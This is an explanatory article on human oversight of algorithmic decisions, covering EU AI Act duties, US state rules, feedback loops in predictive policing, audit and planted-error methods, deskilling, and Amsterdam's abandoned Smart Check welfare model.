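The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt.

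Article 14 is about design, so it mainly concerns the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the duty as designing the system so that people can oversee it, in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to interpret the output, override it, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure, according to the version on activeMind.legal.

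Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also tell people when a high-risk system of the kinds listed above helps to make decisions about them. The article therefore requires someone to have the power to override the system and suspend its use, but lets the organisation choose who.

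The Act has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely, for example by matching faces from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Even without an exemption, this rule might not have prevented an arrest like Angela Lipps's if both people had only compared the same photographs. Article 26 also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects solely because of such a match, so they would have had to look for other evidence.

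The amending text on EUR-Lex leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but it lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including those in Article 14, for AI in products whose safety laws give equivalent protection. It also softens the general duty to train staff, so that organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

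*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides responsibility. Providers must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the article argues that the Act does not adequately address system design and the setting of use, which also affect the bias. The duty to raise awareness is also hard to enforce. An inspector could check that a screen displayed a warning, but could hardly establish whether a caseworker was aware of her bias when she made a decision.

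### Recent rules in American states

Some American states have written rules for particular decisions. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review a denial based on medical necessity before a health insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source. Since 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.

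A requirement for individual review responds to a known problem, which is that a doctor's signature does not prove that the doctor considered the claim. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account and described the process as a way to speed up payment for common tests.

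In 2026 California also banned employers from firing workers by AI alone. The effect of such a ban depends on how much a manager must do before the decision counts as hers. California's privacy regulations are more specific, and businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply with them from January 2027. They count a decision as having human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who can explain a productivity score but cannot overrule a decision based on it would not meet these requirements.

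### Taking the blame without having control

Requiring a human decision also means there is someone to blame when things go wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the person nearest to an automated system can likewise take the blame for its failures, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

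One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but a panel that displayed the valve's actual position might have prevented them.

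A caseworker who approves a wrong flag can be in the same position. If she had too little time to check it properly and the screen showed no reason for the score, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set her workload and chose the screen. Before disciplining anyone, an organisation should ask what each person could have known and changed. A reviewer who had the time and the documents but never opened them is still responsible.

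### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm even when organisations follow them. He examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some emphasised that staff could depart from the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded that all of them depend on abilities people mostly lack, since people often fail to notice an algorithm's errors and add errors of their own. (Later evidence that professionals follow discriminatory advice as often as fair advice supports him.)

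He also argues that the rules legitimise flawed tools. An agency criticised for a biased model can reply that a person always makes the final decision, and the vendor can reply that its product only gives advice. Both replies are misleading if the person cannot correct the bias, but the agency can keep using the model without having to show that it is good enough.

Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. For a benefits model, the evidence could come from a trial in which caseworkers review old claims, some with scores that researchers have deliberately made wrong. If the caseworkers follow the wrong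 scores as often as the right ones, the agency cannot present their review as a safeguard.

Oversight sometimes works, as it mostly did at the Allegheny child welfare hotline. But few people would have known this without the software fault there, and another office may lack what helped the hotline staff. These are reasons to test each arrangement, as Green proposes, rather than assume it works.

Delay is a more serious objection. Agencies rarely have to prove that unaided staff make good decisions, so requiring proof only for algorithms favours the current practice, however bad it is. Suppose staff alone make 140 errors per 1,000 decisions, and staff with a model would make 110. In an office that makes 10,000 decisions a year, waiting a year for approval would cause 300 avoidable errors. But nobody knows the second error rate before a trial, and it might be 160 instead of 110. A small trial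 that measures errors the same way for both methods would answer much of this objection, because it tests the current practice too.

### The case for letting a better model decide

Others object to requiring a human decision at all. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. If a model is more accurate than the people who review it, their corrections may make the results worse, and a claimant who loses money because of a reviewer's mistake gains little from the fact that a human made it. Corrections did make results worse, on average, in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

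This argument is persuasive when the label records what the organisation wants, outcomes are known soon, and mistakes are easy to reverse. Sorting mail or checking a claim for missing pages may meet these conditions. Bail and child welfare decisions do not, because some outcomes are never observed and the labels cover only part of what matters.

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers should specify what the human is there to do, which might be to correct errors, justify the decision to the person affected, or treat that person with dignity. A reviewer who rarely improves on the model may still help a claimant who wants to explain why her records are wrong. An organisation could let the model decide routine cases and assign its staff to appeals, where people bring new information.

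Another option is to let the model grant claims but not refuse them, so that a person examines every claim before it is refused. The rules in Arizona and California partly take this approach, since they require a human to review denials but not approvals. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Checking all of them takes 250 hours. If the model grants 850 automatically, staff can check the other 150 in 37.5 hours, or spend much longer on each.

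The office would pay some claims it should have refused, and it would have to check a random sample of the automatic approvals to estimate how many. In the EU, it would also need a legal basis for these approvals, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions with legal effects whether or not they favour the claimant.

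## Checking the arrangement after deployment

A running system's records usually make it look better than it is. Suppose a benefits office scores 10,000 claims, flags 1,000, examines only those, and finds errors in 140. The office knows that 14 per cent of its flags are correct, but nothing about errors in the other 9,000 claims. If claimants start making a new kind of mistake that the model does not detect, the office's figures will not change.

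The office's decisions also shape the data for the next version of the model. If staff look for errors mainly in one district, they will find them mainly in that district, and a model trained on the results will send staff back there.

### How patrols produce their own evidence

Researchers have studied this feedback loop most closely in predictive policing, in which police use software to decide where to patrol, based on records of past incidents. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, to drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. In a simulation of 2011, police following the algorithm would have targeted Black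 residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the records. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime happened in the areas it was already targeting.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why with a simple model. Each day one officer visits one of two districts, and each district's chance of a visit equals its share of the recorded incidents. Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, but the records start with 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B.

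1. Over 100 days, the officer spends about 60 days in A and 40 in B.
2. She finds a crime on one day in ten, so she records about 6 in A and 4 in B.
3. The totals rise to 66 and 44, which is still a split of 60 to 40.
4. The next 100 days follow the same split.

The new data seem to confirm that A has more crime, and the model never learns that the districts are equal. (Luck in the early days can shift the split, but nothing pulls it towards the truth.)

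If the crime rates differ even slightly, at 10 and 11 per cent, the model eventually sends the officer only to the second district. With rates this close, that would take a very long time, because the second district's total, starting from equal records, would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before the district received 90 per cent of the visits. The drift is much faster when the rates are further apart or the model discards old records. In a simulation of two Oakland districts where the model discarded them, the busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but its share approached 100 per cent over 1,000 days. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

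Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding more of the incidents that officers find in heavily patrolled places. If police spend nine days in ten in A and the tenth in B, the analyst drops nine in ten of the incidents found in A and one in ten of those found in B. With equal crime rates, officers might find about 9 incidents in A and 1 in B over 100 days, and the analyst would keep an average of 0.9 from each. The correction worked in their simulations, but it assumes that recorded crime follows true crime wherever police look, and they acknowledge considerable evidence against that assumption.

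One objection to the Oakland study is that PredPol does not predict drug crime. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison, and that the feedback loop would arise even if the first records were representative. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders said their own research in Los Angeles found about the same arrest rates for people of colour whether software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but analysts who use the same records can create the same loop.

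The size of the effect also varies. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime data from Baltimore and found that bias grew over time in most scenarios but not all, depending on how reported crime shifted between neighbourhoods. Each organisation therefore has to measure whether it has a feedback loop.

### Examining a random sample of unflagged cases

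In the policing model, an officer who chose her district at random each day would learn the true crime rates. An organisation can get this benefit while still acting on its model's flags if it also examines a random sample of unflagged cases.

Suppose the benefits office examines 400 of its 9,000 unflagged claims and finds errors in 4, or 1 per cent. The model therefore probably missed about 90 errors in all, but because the sample contained only 4, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 25 to 230. The model found 140 errors, so it caught about 61 per cent of the total (140 of an estimated 230), but the true figure could be from 38 to 85 per cent.

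If the office examined 1,600 claims and found 16 errors, the estimate would still be 90, but the interval would narrow to roughly 50 to 145. If a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit for the error rate, so a clean sample of 400 would still be compatible with almost 70 missed errors.

A computer should choose the sample, because staff tend to pick suspicious cases. Staff should examine the sampled claims exactly as they examine flagged ones, preferably without knowing which are which. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients*, employees of one Dutch municipality carried out the same investigation whether the model or another method had selected the recipient.

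The main objection is that 396 of the 400 people did nothing wrong. The office can reduce the burden on them by first checking records it already holds and contacting claimants only if something is unclear. A hospital can have a doctor review charts after discharge, which requires no extra tests. Some gaps will remain, since no audit can show how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. This is known as the problem of selective labels.

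The sample is also useful for retraining. When the analyst combines it with the flagged cases, each sampled claim should count 22.5 times (9,000/400), because it represents that many unflagged claims. Without this weighting, the new model would greatly overestimate how common errors are.

### Finding out whether overrides help

Many organisations track how often staff override the model, but this number does not show whether the overrides are correct. The two reviewers described earlier each followed 80 of 100 recommendations, but one made no errors and the other made 32.

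To judge the overrides, someone has to check a random sample of overridden cases without seeing the score or the decision. The sample should also include accepted recommendations, since some of those will be errors the reviewer failed to correct.

This check compares staff with the model, but it does not show whether staff decide better with the score than without it. To find that out, the organisation can calculate every score but hide it in a random share of cases, as researchers did in the Wisconsin pretrial trial, and compare outcomes. The weakness, as in Wisconsin, is that what people learn from the score carries over to cases where it is hidden. For example, if reviewers gradually learn when to trust the model, a long trial that shows them half of the scores will capture only about half of that improvement.

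*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and finds that only 51 dealt with changes of this kind. It proposes measuring four effects. Suppose an office compares four groups of reviewers six months after introducing a model.

| Reviewers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never seen scores | 80% |
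| See scores for the first time | 86% |
| Have seen scores throughout | 83% |
| Saw scores until now, then lost them | 76% |

The immediate effect of the score is +6 points (86 − 80). The habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, is −3 (83 − 86). They add up to the global effect of +3 (83 − 80), usually the only one that trials try to measure. The skilling effect is −4 (76 − 80), so reviewers who lose the score do worse than if they had never had it. An office that knew only the +3 would not realise that the benefit was shrinking, or that its reviewers would do worse than before if it switched the model off.

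These figures don't show why the benefit is shrinking. Reviewers may have begun to accept everything, or grown tired of false alarms and stopped paying attention. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them to find out.

A trial design called a stepped double wedge would randomly assign staff to four groups. One group would always see scores, one would never see them, one would start seeing them at different dates, and one would stop at different dates. The design needs many people. In one simulation, reviewers became steadily more inclined to agree with the model. If this tendency was strong, the design needed at least 175 reviewers to estimate the average overall effect more accurately than hiding scores case by case. If it was weak, the design needed about 3,700. The design also assumes that the model does not change during the trial and that reviewers do not influence each other. The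 second assumption is unlikely to hold in a shared office.

Wang and Baiocchi support the proposal with mathematics and simulations but do not report a trial that used it. An office with 30 reviewers could still introduce the model to them at randomly chosen dates to get a rough idea of how the effect changes.

### Planting errors in the queue

If a model is rarely wrong, an organisation can learn little from ordinary cases about whether reviewers would notice an error. If one score in 100 is wrong, a sample of 400 cases contains about four errors. The organisation can instead plant cases with a known answer and a deliberately wrong score. Spatola recommends that public agencies test whether staff can still detect a model's failures after repeated use, and planting errors is one way to test this.

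Airports have used a similar method for years. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then displays a notice that it was a test. The method is useful because people often miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

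Specialists also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. A one-off test full of errors will therefore overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work, so planted errors have to be rare.

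These studies tested whether people find a rare object or disease, which is a slightly different task from noticing a wrong score. A benefits office could test whether its reviewers notice wrong scores by taking 50 closed claims whose correct outcomes it knows, attaching wrong scores to them and adding them to the queue over three months. If reviewers corrected 35, the office would estimate that they catch 70 per cent of such errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 55 to 82 per cent.

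There are several objections to this practice:

- A planted case could lead to a real decision, such as a letter stopping someone's payments. The office needs a reliable way to intercept it first. A hospital should not send a false alert about a real patient, because a nurse might leave someone who needs her.
- Staff may feel that managers are trying to trap them. Telling them in advance that planted cases exist, and not using the results to discipline anyone, should reduce this.
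- Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, for instance by their old dates, and do well only on those.
- The test takes time. At 15 minutes each, 50 claims take 12.5 hours.
- Too many wrong scores would teach reviewers to distrust a good model.

For most offices, a few dozen planted cases a year are probably worth the trouble if a wrong decision can do serious harm and natural errors are scarce.

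### Losing the skill to work without the model

Reviewers can correct a model only if they can still do the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines this ability. Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator to monitor the system and handle whatever they could not automate. Operators no longer practise the ordinary work, yet they have to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before.

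The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate before and after the introduction, using only examinations that doctors performed without AI. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

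| | Three months before AI | Three months after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large for 19 experienced doctors after three months. But Sánchez points out that a general trend, different patients or the season could also explain it, because nobody assigned the doctors or periods at random. Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians.

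Newer work has not settled the question. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. They compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could account for the result. The doctors were also beginners, who may learn from a system that points out polyps, whereas experienced doctors may stop searching as hard. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on learning and deskilling as scarce, and notes that studies in everyday practice have cast doubt on whether AI raises detection at all.

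An organisation can keep reviewers used to reading the records for themselves by regularly giving them cases without a score. A reviewer who handles 30 cases a day, a tenth of them without a score, gets about 60 such cases a month. This also prepares the office to carry on if the model is suspended. The hidden-score cases in a trial can serve the same purpose.

This practice is less useful for rare conditions. If 2 per cent of cases have the condition, 60 cases will include about one. Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right, which may take months with live cases. Old cases with known outcomes solve both problems. In a laboratory study published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when targets became rare again. New staff need to practise on such cases before they start using the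 model, because they have not yet learned the skill that later practice is meant to preserve.

Nobody has established how much practice is enough. Before launch, the organisation should measure how accurately people decide without the model, so that it has a baseline when it repeats the measurement later.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model called Smart Check on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, based on documents, code and test results that the city released. The city meant Smart Check to replace caseworkers' first screening of applications and pick out those that needed investigation. More than half of the existing investigations found no wrongdoing, and the city hoped to run fewer investigations and find more errors.

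The city took unusual care. Its developers chose a readable type of model with 15 features, leaving out gender, nationality and age. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations and consulted the city's data protection officer and outside experts. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, when the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff received instructions and training on automation bias.

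The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some features but still opposed the project. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators checked the results without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. The city had chosen this measure of fairness because it reflects how the burden of needless investigations is shared. The gap ran the other way for the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6 per cent for Dutch applicants and 33.3 per cent for non-Dutch applicants.

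The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The developers then changed the weights of cases in the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often.

These gains disappeared in the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold could have produced fewer flags, but would not obviously have removed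 the new bias.

Some of that bias could be due to chance. Suppose, to take an invented example, that 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher would mean wrongly flagging 14.6 per cent of the women, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size in groups this small. The project manager and others wanted to continue the pilot for perhaps another 12 months. But the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating, and continuing would have exposed real applicants to that risk. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

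Sweden's social insurance agency stopped much later. Computer Weekly reports that it had scored applicants since 2013 and did not stop using its model for checks on one child-related benefit until the data protection authority was inspecting it.

### Writing stopping conditions in advance

Amsterdam had said what it wanted from the model, so its officials could tell that the pilot had failed, but they still had to argue about whether the results were bad enough to stop it. An organisation can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on limits before launch, when nobody yet has results to defend. The limits below are examples for a welfare model. The people who answer for any harm should set the real numbers after hearing from those affected.

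| What the office measures | When it suspends the model |
|---|---|
| Investigations | The model causes more of them than caseworkers did, two months in a row |
| Share of investigations that find an error | After 500 investigations, it is less than 5 points above the caseworkers' share |
| Wrongly flagged applicants in each group | One group's rate is over 1.2 times another's, and the gap is too large to put down to chance |
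| Errors among unflagged applications | The random sample suggests that the model misses more than half of all errors |
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch fewer than 60 per cent |
| Decisions made without the score | Accuracy falls more than 5 points below its level before launch |
| The checks themselves | Nobody has carried them out for a month |

A small pilot may not show whether a gap between groups is real, so the limit on group differences needs a further rule. The office could extend the pilot once, for a fixed period, and stop it if the answer is still unclear. It should also decide in advance how often to test, because repeated testing makes a false warning more likely. Over twelve independent monthly tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false warning is 46 per cent. Fewer scheduled tests or a stricter standard for each would reduce this risk, but the office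 should still be able to suspend the pilot immediately if an applicant is seriously harmed.

Several of these limits depend on comparing the model with caseworkers, so some applications have to go through the old process during the pilot. Accounts differ on whether this happened with Smart Check. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening and that the city therefore could not compare the two.

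The plan also has to state what staff will do after a suspension, and the office should apply the same measures to that process. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.
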